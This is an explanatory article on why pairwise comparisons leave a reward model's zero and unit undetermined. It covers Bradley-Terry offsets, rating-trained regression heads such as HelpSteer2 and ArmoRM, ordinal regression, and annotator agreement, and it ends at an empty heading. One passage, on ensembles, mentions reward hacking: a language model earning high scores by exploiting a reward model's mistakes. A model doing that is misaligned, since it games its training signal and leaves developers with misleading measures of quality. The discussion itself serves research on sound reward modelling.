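# Fixing the zero and the unit of reward model scores: ratings, centering penalties and reference responses

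## What do pairwise comparisons leave undetermined in a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y), meant to measure how good the response is. Developers build them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making language models more useful, because RLHF requires scoring far more responses than people could grade by hand.

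The training data usually contain preferences without scores. Annotators, who may be people or language models, mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model from these data. Developers take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then adjust the network until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number.

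The finished reward model has several uses. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the language model toward responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so it compares only responses to the same prompt, as the annotators did. Developers also filter training data by ranking responses to thousands of prompts in one list and keeping the top of it, which means comparing responses to different prompts, something no annotator did.

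### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y1 to response y2 at

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Conversely, the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the preference, ln(P/(1 − P)).

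Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If the preferred response is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. This is a pairwise loss, meaning that it depends on the two scores only through the gap between them. (A pointwise loss, by contrast, depends on the score of a single response.)

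Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which human choices would follow this curve. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. If the distribution is Gaussian instead, the same argument gives an older model due to Thurstone. People's choices may not meet these assumptions, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) contains a proof that some sets of pairwise preferences fit no Bradley-Terry scores. The simplest case is when a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. But the scale of the scores is ambiguous even when every assumption holds.

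### The free constants

Take any reward model r and add to it a quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Call the result r′. Then

r′(x,y1) − r′(x,y2) = [r(x,y1) + C(x)] − [r(x,y2) + C(x)] = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2),

and therefore σ(r′(x,y1) − r′(x,y2)) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)).

Adding a prompt offset C(x) to the reward changes neither the predicted preference between two responses to the same prompt nor the loss. For example, C(x) could be plus 5 for every question about cooking and minus 40 for every question about contract law.

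Suppose prompt A has two responses of true quality 4 and 3, and prompt B has two of true quality 1 and 0. Suppose also that one point of quality corresponds to exactly one unit of log-odds in the annotators' preferences. Since σ(1) = 0.73, 73 percent of annotators prefer the better response in each pair, so the data for the good pair and the bad pair look identical. The following three reward models fit these data equally well.

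| Reward model | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse | Top two of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal true quality | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both responses to A |
| Each pair centered on zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | one response to each |
| A and B the wrong way round | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | both responses to B |

Filtering this small pool down to its best half gives the right answer with the first model, discards the second-best response with the second, and keeps exactly the wrong half with the third. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.73 more precise. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, wouldn't reveal the problem either. It counts how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses to the same prompt, and all three models would do so every time.

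We can describe a pair of scores by its gap, the difference between them, and its midpoint, their average. Pairs A and B both have a gap of 1, but their midpoints are 3.5 and 0.5, respectively. Comparisons provide information about the gaps but don't determine the midpoints.

Much less is left undetermined in sports rankings, for which statisticians first used the Bradley-Terry model. Teams meet many opponents, so a chain of matches links every team to every other. Only a global offset remains, meaning that adding 10 to every score, for example, changes no prediction. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), one suitable linear constraint on the scores is enough to identify them if the graph of comparisons is connected. Public chatbot leaderboards easily meet this condition. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons,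 in which each model played over 26,000 matches on average.

In reward-model data, by contrast, a typical response is compared only once, with another response to the same prompt. The graph therefore splits into separate parts, one for each prompt, and each part has its own constant. With a thousand prompts there are a thousand free constants. One combination of them is the global offset, which doesn't affect any ranking. The other 999 determine how the prompts' scores sit relative to one another, and so which responses a filter keeps. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make the same point about whole domains in *ResponseRank*. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Comparisons across prompts would connect the parts, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the custom of avoiding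 them, but annotators would then have to judge whether a fine poem is better than a mediocre program.

For some purposes, the offset C(x) doesn't matter. Best-of-n sampling picks the same response whatever C(x) is. In reinforcement learning, C(x) shifts the expected reward on a prompt by the same amount however the language model behaves, so it cannot change which behavior is best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes this result as a lemma for the standard objective with a penalty on drift. The paper also warns that the training signal can be very noisy without some normalization, and notes that earlier projects subtracted the score of a human-written response to address this.

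Real offsets may also vary less between prompts than the algebra permits, because a reward model is one network with shared weights, and training does not draw a fresh constant for each prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged the scores that a reward model gave them. For one Bradley-Terry reward model, a linear predictor given only a numerical representation of the prompt explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variation in these averages on held-out prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. The averages need not have been predictable from the prompt, because they contain the arbitrary constant. The researchers offer two guesses about why they were. Training sets have many prompts and few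 responses to each, which may push the network toward a single scale; and some responses, such as refusals, lose their comparisons whatever the prompt, which gives different prompts something in common.

An offset can be predictable from the prompt and still be unrelated to quality, as it would be if a model added 5 to the score of every cooking response. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared each prompt's average score with the average human rating of the same responses. On HelpSteer, a data set with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, the correlation across prompts ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. Some of the reward models in that test had learned from ratings, so the correlation can't be attributed entirely to training on comparisons. Still, prompt offsets don't seem to be random, even though the loss leaves them undetermined. Something in the pretrained network or the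 mix of data partly determines them, but a developer has no guarantee that it will do so again in the next model.

### What a difference of one stands for

The third free quantity is the unit, meaning what a reward difference of one represents. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it always represents one unit of log-odds, or a 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. How large a difference in quality produces that preference depends on the annotators.

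The two responses to prompt A differ by one point of quality. If a careful team of annotators picks the better one 95 percent of the time, the fitted score gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If a hurried team picks it 60 percent of the time, the gap is about 0.4. The difference in quality is the same in both cases, but the first reward model puts their scores about seven times as far apart as the second.

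Comparison data determine only the ratio of the rewards' scale to the noise in people's choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) studies a model whose rewards are weighted sums and whose choices have a temperature, a number that grows as choices become noisier. The likelihood depends on the weights divided by the temperature, so doubling both changes no probability. Fixing the scale therefore requires a constraint, which in that paper is that the weights sum to one. Ordinary reward models have no separate temperature, and their scores absorb the noise, as Sun and colleagues note. Since people agree more readily about arithmetic than about poetry, the same difference in quality may well correspond to different log-odds within one data set.

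The unit doesn't affect best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. It does affect reinforcement learning. Under the standard objective, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. Because the scale of the rewards depends on how much annotators disagreed, developers who tune β by hand are also correcting for that disagreement.

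Comparisons determine the gap between two responses' scores only when labels conflict. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is finite, close to 1. But most data sets have a single label for each pair. The loss on such a pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that taking the single label at face value implies a preference probability of 1, which requires the gap to go to infinity.

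Factors other than the label limit how large the gap between two scores grows. A smooth network gives similar responses similar scores, so when annotators disagree on similar pairs, each pair limits the gap in the other. Developers also stop training early; Lambert reports that a single pass through the data is the most common practice. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on people's preferences and partly on the training schedule. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how well learned gaps correlate with true ones, using simulations with known true values and small training sets. The correlation was about 0.5 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training and between 0.56 and 0.68 for their own method, which also used simulated response times to estimate the strength of each preference. On this evidence, a gap from a comparison-trained model is only a rough measure of strength of preference, though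 toy simulations may not carry over to large reward models.

### Choosing a scale and learning one

An anchor is anything that fixes the zero or the unit of a reward scale. There are two quite different ways to get one, and papers on reward models do not always distinguish between them.

Anchoring by convention picks one of the many scales that fit equally well, and adds no information about quality. Statisticians routinely do this with the Bradley-Terry model, for instance by requiring that all scores sum to zero or that one chosen competitor has a score of zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) studies how the choice of constraint affects the estimates; it does not affect the predicted probabilities. The second row of the table above also uses a convention, which sets every midpoint to zero. This makes the scores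 unique, but it gives the better response to B, of quality 1, the same score as the better response to A, of quality 4.

Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, sets each prompt's offset by a subtler convention. Its implied reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one, which fixes the prompt's offset in the same way whether its responses are good or bad.

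An anchor by information uses additional data about how good responses are. If a rater gives the better response to A a 4 and the better response to B a 1, the scores for A and B can no longer shift independently, which rules out the third row of the table. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) analyzes a Gaussian model in which every response has both an average reward and a spread. Preferences alone cannot identify both, but they can be determined if labels on single responses provide the probability that each response's quality exceeds each of two thresholds.

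Even here, the global offset and the unit are always partly a matter of choice. Somebody has to decide that the rating scale starts at 0 and that each step counts as one point, much as somebody had to decide where zero degrees Celsius would be. But the relative position of A and B is a matter of fact and can be determined only from information.

### When reward models vote

Free offsets cause problems for combining reward models as well as for filtering, and when models are combined, the offsets affect even comparisons within a single prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to limit reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. They trained groups of five reward models and merged the scores, on the theory that different models make different mistakes. A cautious rule such as the median or the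 minimum should keep one model's mistakenly high score from deciding the result. But they point out that medians and minimums are meaningless if each model has its own offset C(x).

Three members and two responses are enough to see why.

| | First response | Second response | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | first |
| Member 2 | 12 | 11 | first |
| Member 3 | −9 | −8 | second |
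| Minimum | −9 | −8 | second |
| Median | 2 | 1 | first |
| Member 3 with 15 added to both scores | 6 | 7 | second |
| New minimum | 2 | 1 | first |
| New median | 6 | 7 | second |

Adding 15 to both of member 3's scores changes neither its preferences nor its training loss, but it reverses which response scores higher under the minimum and under the median. With offsets this far apart, the minimum follows the ranking of the lowest-scoring member and the median follows that of the middle one, regardless of how the other members rank the responses. The offsets don't change which response has the higher plain average, because they add the same amount to both, but a member with a larger unit would still have more than its share of influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the offsets in their ensembles with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair, and so their midpoint,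 toward zero without penalizing the gap between them. They noted that reward models trained on labels for single responses don't need this fix.

That repair made the median usable, but it would not show that A's responses are better than B's. For any remedy, we should therefore ask which of the three quantities it fixes (the global offset, the prompt offsets or the unit), and whether it does so with new information about quality or by convention. We should also ask how many labels it requires and whether it makes the model less accurate at ranking two responses to the same prompt, which comparisons already handle well.

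## How does training on ratings fix a reward model's scale?

The most direct way to learn whether prompt A's responses are better than prompt B's is to ask people how good each response is. For *HelpSteer2*, a data set from NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade single responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes defined in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Helpfulness is the overall grade. Correctness means including the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means clear and consistent expression. Complexity is the depth of expertise, and verbosity is the amount of detail.

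The reward model has the same structure as one trained on comparisons, but its final linear layer, called a regression head, outputs five numbers instead of one. If h is the network's internal state at the final token of the response, the predicted score for attribute j is w_j · h, where w_j is a list of weights trained along with the rest of the network. Training minimizes the squared difference between each predicted score and the annotators' rating. This loss is pointwise, meaning that it doesn't depend on the other response to the same prompt.

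### The expected rating

Take one response to one prompt. Let R be the rating that a randomly chosen annotator would give it, and let m be the average of R over annotators. If the model outputs the score s, its expected squared error is

E[(s − R)²] = (s − m)² + Var(R).

The second term is the annotators' disagreement, which no choice of s can reduce. The first term is zero only when s equals m. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the trained model therefore outputs the expected rating for each prompt and response.

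Adding a prompt offset C(x) to such a model raises the expected loss on every response to x by C(x)². For example, adding 5 to the score of every cooking response would raise the expected loss on each by 25, but would not change a pairwise loss. The three reward models that fitted the comparison data equally well for prompts A and B therefore have different expected losses on ratings. We assume here that ratings match true quality on average, and leave out the disagreement term, which is the same for all three models.

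| Reward model | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal true quality | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each pair centered on zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.25 |
| A and B the wrong way round | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Training on ratings also fixes the unit. Doubling the scores in the first row to 8, 6, 2 and 0 would raise the average squared error from 0 to 6.5. A difference of one between two scores means a difference of one point in average rating, and a score of zero means that every rater gives the response the lowest rating.

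Noise affects this unit less than it affects log-odds. Hurried annotators shrink the gaps that a Bradley-Terry model learns, but random errors in ratings don't change the average if they cancel out. They can't fully cancel out at the ends of the scale, because annotators can't overrate a response that deserves a 4. Suppose each annotator ignores the response one time in five and picks a level at random. A response of quality q then has an average rating of 0.8q + 0.4, so a 4 becomes 3.6, a 0 becomes 0.4, and the scale shrinks by a fifth.

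A single rating also gives a score a finite target, because squared error rises once the score passes the rating, whereas a single comparison sets no finite target for the gap between two scores. Real networks pull scores toward the middle because they estimate the expected rating given whatever they can detect. If a network can't distinguish sound proofs that deserve a 4 from equally common flawed ones that deserve a 0, its best output for both is 2.

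In practice, the scores stay on the scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that rating-trained models typically gave scores between 0 and 4, while the scores of the best comparison-trained model ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on the responses in RewardBench. The comparison-trained model had started as a rating-trained predictor of helpfulness, but its scores moved off the rating scale after further training on comparisons, followed by a step that extrapolated the change in its weights. The paper recommends rating-trained models for filtering training data because a developer can set an absolute threshold.

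### From steering to scoring

The method began as an alternative to reinforcement learning. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to read a response and write out its attributes as text, such as quality 6, toxicity 0 and humor 9. The labels came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of rated conversations, whose scores the researchers converted to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They used this predictor to label a larger body of conversations and trained a second language model to write a response from a prompt and a set of attribute values. A user could ask it for quality 9 and toxicity 0. Such a request only makes sense if a 9 means roughly the same thing on every prompt, so SteerLM needed absolute scores.

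Unlike a regression head, SteerLM's predictor learned a probability for each level and output the most probable one. If it gives a response a 40 percent chance of a 9 and a 30 percent chance each of a 5 and a 4, it outputs 9, although the expected rating is 6.3. Treating the levels as separate words avoids any assumption about the distances between them, but picking only the most likely word discards the rest of the distribution.

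HelpSteer replaced the text predictor with a regression head for each attribute, which Wang and colleagues found worked better. They still used the scores for steering. In HelpSteer2, the same kind of model also supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Steering required the probability of each rating level, which a regression head doesn't supply. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the predicted score by four to get a number r between 0 and 1, and assumed that the ratings, scaled the same way, follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on that interval, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r) and mean r. They chose 24 to match the training data as a whole, so a predicted helpfulness of 3 always has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, however much annotators disagree about the particular response.

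NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the largest model in this line, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters and was trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings. NVIDIA used its scores in two ways that require a common scale across prompts. It discarded synthetic dialogues that scored below a set threshold, and it compared machine-written prompts with prompts from real users. One language model answered both sets, and its answers to the machine-written prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average, so NVIDIA concluded that the real prompts were harder. If each prompt's offset had been free, that difference could have been an accident of training.

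Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, extended the approach to 19 attributes from eight data sets. To build their model, ArmoRM, they froze the weights of a Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted only a new linear layer on its internal states to the ratings. The data sets used different scales, so the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. A 2 on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 becomes 0.5, and so does a 5.5 on UltraFeedback's scale of 1 to 10, but nobody has established that the two grades describe equally good responses. Paid annotators rated HelpSteer, and the language model GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under different instructions, so the researchers kept the two data sets' helpfulness ratings as separate attributes.

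### Combining the attributes

Reinforcement learning needs one reward, and a regression head supplies several. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum that they called goodness:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

The weights are the same for every prompt, so the weighted sum adds no prompt-specific offset. A response that gets 0 on all three attributes still scores 0, and one that gets 4 on all three scores 7.6. But the unit is no longer a rating point, since a one-point improvement on all three attributes adds 1.9. The researchers chose these weights because they best separated better from worse responses to RewardBench prompts. That test can help set only the ratios between the weights, because doubling all three would leave every ranking unchanged. Their total of 1.9 is therefore a convention.

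They changed the scale again before reinforcement learning, by subtracting the mean goodness of the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation. This moved the zero from the bottom of the rating scale to the average HelpSteer2 response, which is fairly good, since the human ratings imply a mean of about 5.9. The change does not harm comparisons between prompts, because the researchers subtracted the same number everywhere, so ratings still determine where A stands relative to B. A model that predicts only helpfulness, as one of the HelpSteer2-Preference models does, needs no weights to combine attribute scores.

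ArmoRM's scheme is more flexible but has a less obvious drawback. A small gating network sets the attribute weights separately for each prompt, so that safety can count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer. The weights can't be negative and sum to one. Before applying them, Wang and colleagues subtract from each attribute a multiple of the predicted verbosity, chosen so that the adjusted attribute doesn't correlate with verbosity on a reference data set. Then they train the gating network on comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss, keeping everything else frozen.

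That last step partly undoes the anchor. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 0.9 and 0.8 on one adjusted attribute, and 0.5 and 0.4 on another. The gap between the combined rewards is 0.1 however the gating network splits the weight between the two attributes, but their midpoint can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85. The pairwise loss on this pair is the same throughout that range, and the network may learn one mixture for this prompt and a different one for the next. The resulting prompt offset is limited, because a weighted average stays within the range of the attribute scores, which keep their anchor. Anyone filtering across prompts would still be safer using one of ArmoRM's attributes than its final reward.

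The final reward also has an unusual unit. It doesn't have to be in log-odds, because the Bradley-Terry loss multiplies it during training by an adjustable factor, β, which starts at 100. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for analyzing reward models, reports an average gap between preferred and rejected responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a single-output model from Skywork. Multiplied by β's starting value, ArmoRM's gaps would be 2 to 10 units of log-odds, similar to the Skywork model's. Most of the apparent difference in confidence may therefore be a difference in units.

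More recent work tends to treat ratings as a supplement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that a shortage of good multi-attribute ratings limits models that rely on them alone. They train one network with two heads, a regression head for HelpSteer2's attributes and one for comparisons. A developer can take the reward from the comparison head, the average of the attribute scores, or an average of both heads. Only the average of the attribute scores is in rating points. The comparison head has the usual free offset, and part of that offset remains when the two heads are averaged.

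### What the ratings themselves measure

Training on ratings ties scores to average ratings, which may be an imperfect guide to quality. The grades from 0 to 4 form a Likert scale, a short series of ordered levels common in surveys. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but squared error and averages also depend on the two steps being the same size. Suppose annotators split evenly between 0 and 4 on one response and all give a 2 to another, so that both average 2. If a 0 and a 4 are really worth 0 and 4, the second response is better when a 2 is worth 2.5 and worse when it is worth 1.5.

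According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), treating ordered levels as evenly spaced produces systematic reversals in estimated effects that more data doesn't remove. The paper is about leaderboards, but a regression head relies on the same assumption. How much this matters depends on how far annotators disagree. If everyone gives one response a 3 and another a 4, no change in spacing can reverse their order. HelpSteer2 leaves out responses whose helpfulness grades differ by more than two points, which excludes splits as extreme as the one above.

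Crowding at the top of the scale is harder to avoid. Average coherence was 3.30 in HelpSteer and 3.64 in HelpSteer2, where stronger language models had written the responses. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which Wang and colleagues think is probably because most responses were now coherent. Helpfulness ratings are less crowded, with an average of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 1.27, but five levels still miss many differences in quality. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators compare the two responses in each pair as well as rate them. In 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A regression head can recover some of these differences, because the slightly better kind of response will get the higher grade more often across the data set, unless every annotator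 gives both kinds a 4.

Grading on a curve would do more damage, because it would bring the prompt offset back through the labels. Suppose prompt B is a difficult legal question, and annotators make allowances for that by rating its responses 3 and 2 when their true quality is 1 and 0. The regression head will learn those inflated ratings. If the annotators made full allowance and rated B's responses 4 and 3, a filter would not favor A's responses over B's. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, since the training loss measures only how well scores match ratings.

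The instructions to annotators help keep grades consistent by describing each level. On the helpfulness scale, a 4 means perfectly helpful, a 3 mostly helpful and a 0 not helpful. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response independently, while HelpSteer2's rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher grade. This should make the gaps between grades more accurate, but it may also encourage annotators to compare the two responses and pay less attention to the descriptions.

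Some indirect evidence suggests that annotators don't fully adjust their ratings for a prompt's difficulty. If they did, NVIDIA's model should have given about the same average helpfulness score on the machine-written and the real prompts, provided it had learned the annotators' habits. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness also falls slightly as prompts get longer (a correlation of −0.08) and as conversations have more turns (−0.05), which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that language models do worse on follow-up questions. But all these results would also be compatible with annotators adjusting partly for difficulty. The correlations that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found between prompts' average scores and their average ratings can't settle whether annotators do this, because human ratings were their standard of quality.

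Differences in how strictly annotators grade can create prompt offsets too. Dong and colleagues note that some people demand more than others before giving full marks, and they expect a model that learns from many annotators to average out these differences. This should work if each annotator gets a random mix of prompts. But if strict annotators grade law and lenient ones grade cooking, the model learns to give every response about law a lower score because its graders were strict.

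### Predicting the level

Statisticians have a standard way to avoid assuming equal steps. In ordinal regression, the network produces a latent score s(x,y), which is a position on a continuous line, and a set of thresholds divides the line into rating levels. Five levels need four thresholds. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the most common version, the ordered logit model. With the levels numbered from 0 to 4 and ζ_k as the threshold just above level k, it is

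P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s(x,y)).

The probability of a level is the difference between two neighboring values of this expression, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed rating. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1, 0 and 2. A response with a latent score of 1 then has a 27 percent chance of a 4, a 46 percent chance of a 3 and a 15 percent chance of a 2. Raising the latent score to 2 increases the chance of a 4 to 50 percent. Level 3 covers two units of the line in this example, and level 2 covers one. In a real model, the data would determine these widths.

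The first of the two remaining conventions is the zero point. Adding 10 to every latent score and every threshold changes no probability, so a developer must fix one point, for example by setting the lowest threshold to zero. This choice shifts the scores for all prompts by the same amount. Because all prompts share the same thresholds, adding 10 to the scores for prompt A alone would change the predicted ratings of A's responses and make them fit the data worse. Ratings therefore identify the relative position of the prompts here too, without the assumption of equal steps.

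The unit also has to be set by convention, because multiplying the scores, the thresholds and the spread of the annotators' noise by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ordered logit model sets the unit by holding the spread constant. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a similar model with normally distributed noise and sets the noise variance to 1. Both models measure score differences relative to the noise, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and so have the same problem when annotators agree more on some subjects than on others. A developer could instead fix two of the thresholds, say at 0.5 and 3.5, and estimate the spread, which would give scores that look like ratings.

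An ordinal model can also include the annotators' strictness. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends for leaderboards, has separate terms for the language model's ability, the item's difficulty and the rater's severity. Difficulty and severity affect the predicted rating only through their sum, so if each prompt has a single rater who grades nothing else, it's impossible to tell a hard prompt from a harsh rater. Raters need to overlap across prompts. A reward model would then correct for severity but not for difficulty, since a poor answer to a hard question is still poor.

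Unlike squared error, ordinal regression doesn't give the scores a finite target. If a model can place every latent score between the right pair of thresholds, it can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all the scores and thresholds by ever larger numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the solutions are unbounded in this way unless training includes a penalty on size. They apply ordinal regression to graded comparisons, in which annotators say that one response is slightly or significantly better than another. The thresholds then divide up the gap r(x,y1) − r(x,y2), and the prompt offset C(x) cancels out of this gap, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. Fixing the prompt offsets requires annotators to grade the responses one at a time.

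## How consistent are human ratings, and what do they cost to collect?

If an annotator rates every response a point too low, the error doesn't change which response wins a comparison, but it does enter the data that a regression head learns from. Ratings can therefore fix the zero and unit of a reward model's scores only to the extent that annotators agree on how to use the rating scale. The HelpSteer2 team and its labeling company discarded about half of the annotations to reach a level of agreement they were satisfied with.

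### Collecting HelpSteer2's ratings

In the original HelpSteer, one annotator rated each response. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues required at least three annotators per response. They hired about 1,000 people in the United States through the labeling company Scale AI. If the three helpfulness grades were more than two points apart, two more people graded the response. The researchers left out prompts that called for programming or for a language other than English, because they couldn't expect these annotators to judge the answers.

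The worked examples in the guidelines show how fine some distinctions between grades are. One prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. In the guidelines, the answer "No" scores 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same meaning scores 3. A careful annotator could easily have given both a 4.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4.

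| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvements clarified the instructions, for example on whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when rating coherence. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most out of up to five per response. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points.

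Clearer instructions can make people more consistent. But keeping only the closest three of five grades, or dropping the responses people disagree about, raises kappa even if nobody becomes more consistent. The kappa of 0.791 describes only the ratings left after this filtering, so two new annotators rating a new response would probably agree less. Not all disagreement is error, either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of a set of open-ended responses and found that the spread of ratings varied greatly between responses.

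About half of all annotations were discarded. If each of the 21,362 responses in the final data set kept three annotations, the project kept about 64,000 and would have collected about 128,000, or six for every response it kept. The paper explains how Scale AI sets pay but gives no price or time per response.

### Do people agree more when they compare?

A common argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than ratings and so make them more reliably. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this on 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen university students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 chose between two translations of the same sentence or declared no preference. The researchers had picked pairs that differed clearly in quality by an automatic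 measure, which should have made comparing easier.

The two groups were about equally reliable. Agreement between students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (again 1 for perfect and 0 for chance), was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. When students saw the same items again, they matched their earlier answers better in comparisons (alpha 0.51) than in ratings (0.40), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They found comparing only slightly easier than rating, with scores of 5.7 and 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease.

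Reward models trained on the ratings also did better than models trained on the comparisons. Their scores had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the number of edits needed to match a reference translation, against −0.13 for the comparison-trained models. More negative is better, since higher scores should go with fewer edits. With so few labels, both correlations are weak. Kreutzer and colleagues also noticed that a student who declared no preference couldn't indicate whether both translations were good or both were bad. Such a label is evidence that the two translations' scores are close together, but not of where the midpoint between them lies.

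In more recent work with professionals, comparisons had a modest advantage. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same translators judge the same texts in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and picking the better of two. Agreement between annotators on which translation was better, measured by alpha, was 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively for Chinese to English, and 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24 for English to German. Marking errors side by side gave the largest gain, while picking the better translation was barely more reliable than marking errors in one at a time.

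Annotators also marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When both translations contained the same error, annotators marked it identically in 24 percent of cases for Chinese and 40 percent for German if they worked on one translation at a time, and in 67 and 78 percent if they saw both. This supports HelpSteer2's practice of having each annotator grade a prompt's two responses in sequence. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) reports lower disagreement from clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a color-coded scale with discrete levels, and the best results when annotators rated three translations at once.

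All this evidence is about translations of the same text. For a prompt offset, it matters more whether people grade consistently across prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts judged by the same person. In PRISM, a data set of people's conversations with language models, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Similar prompts aren't identical, and some responses may have deserved different scores, but these gaps are large for ratings from one person.

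### The same responses, rated and compared

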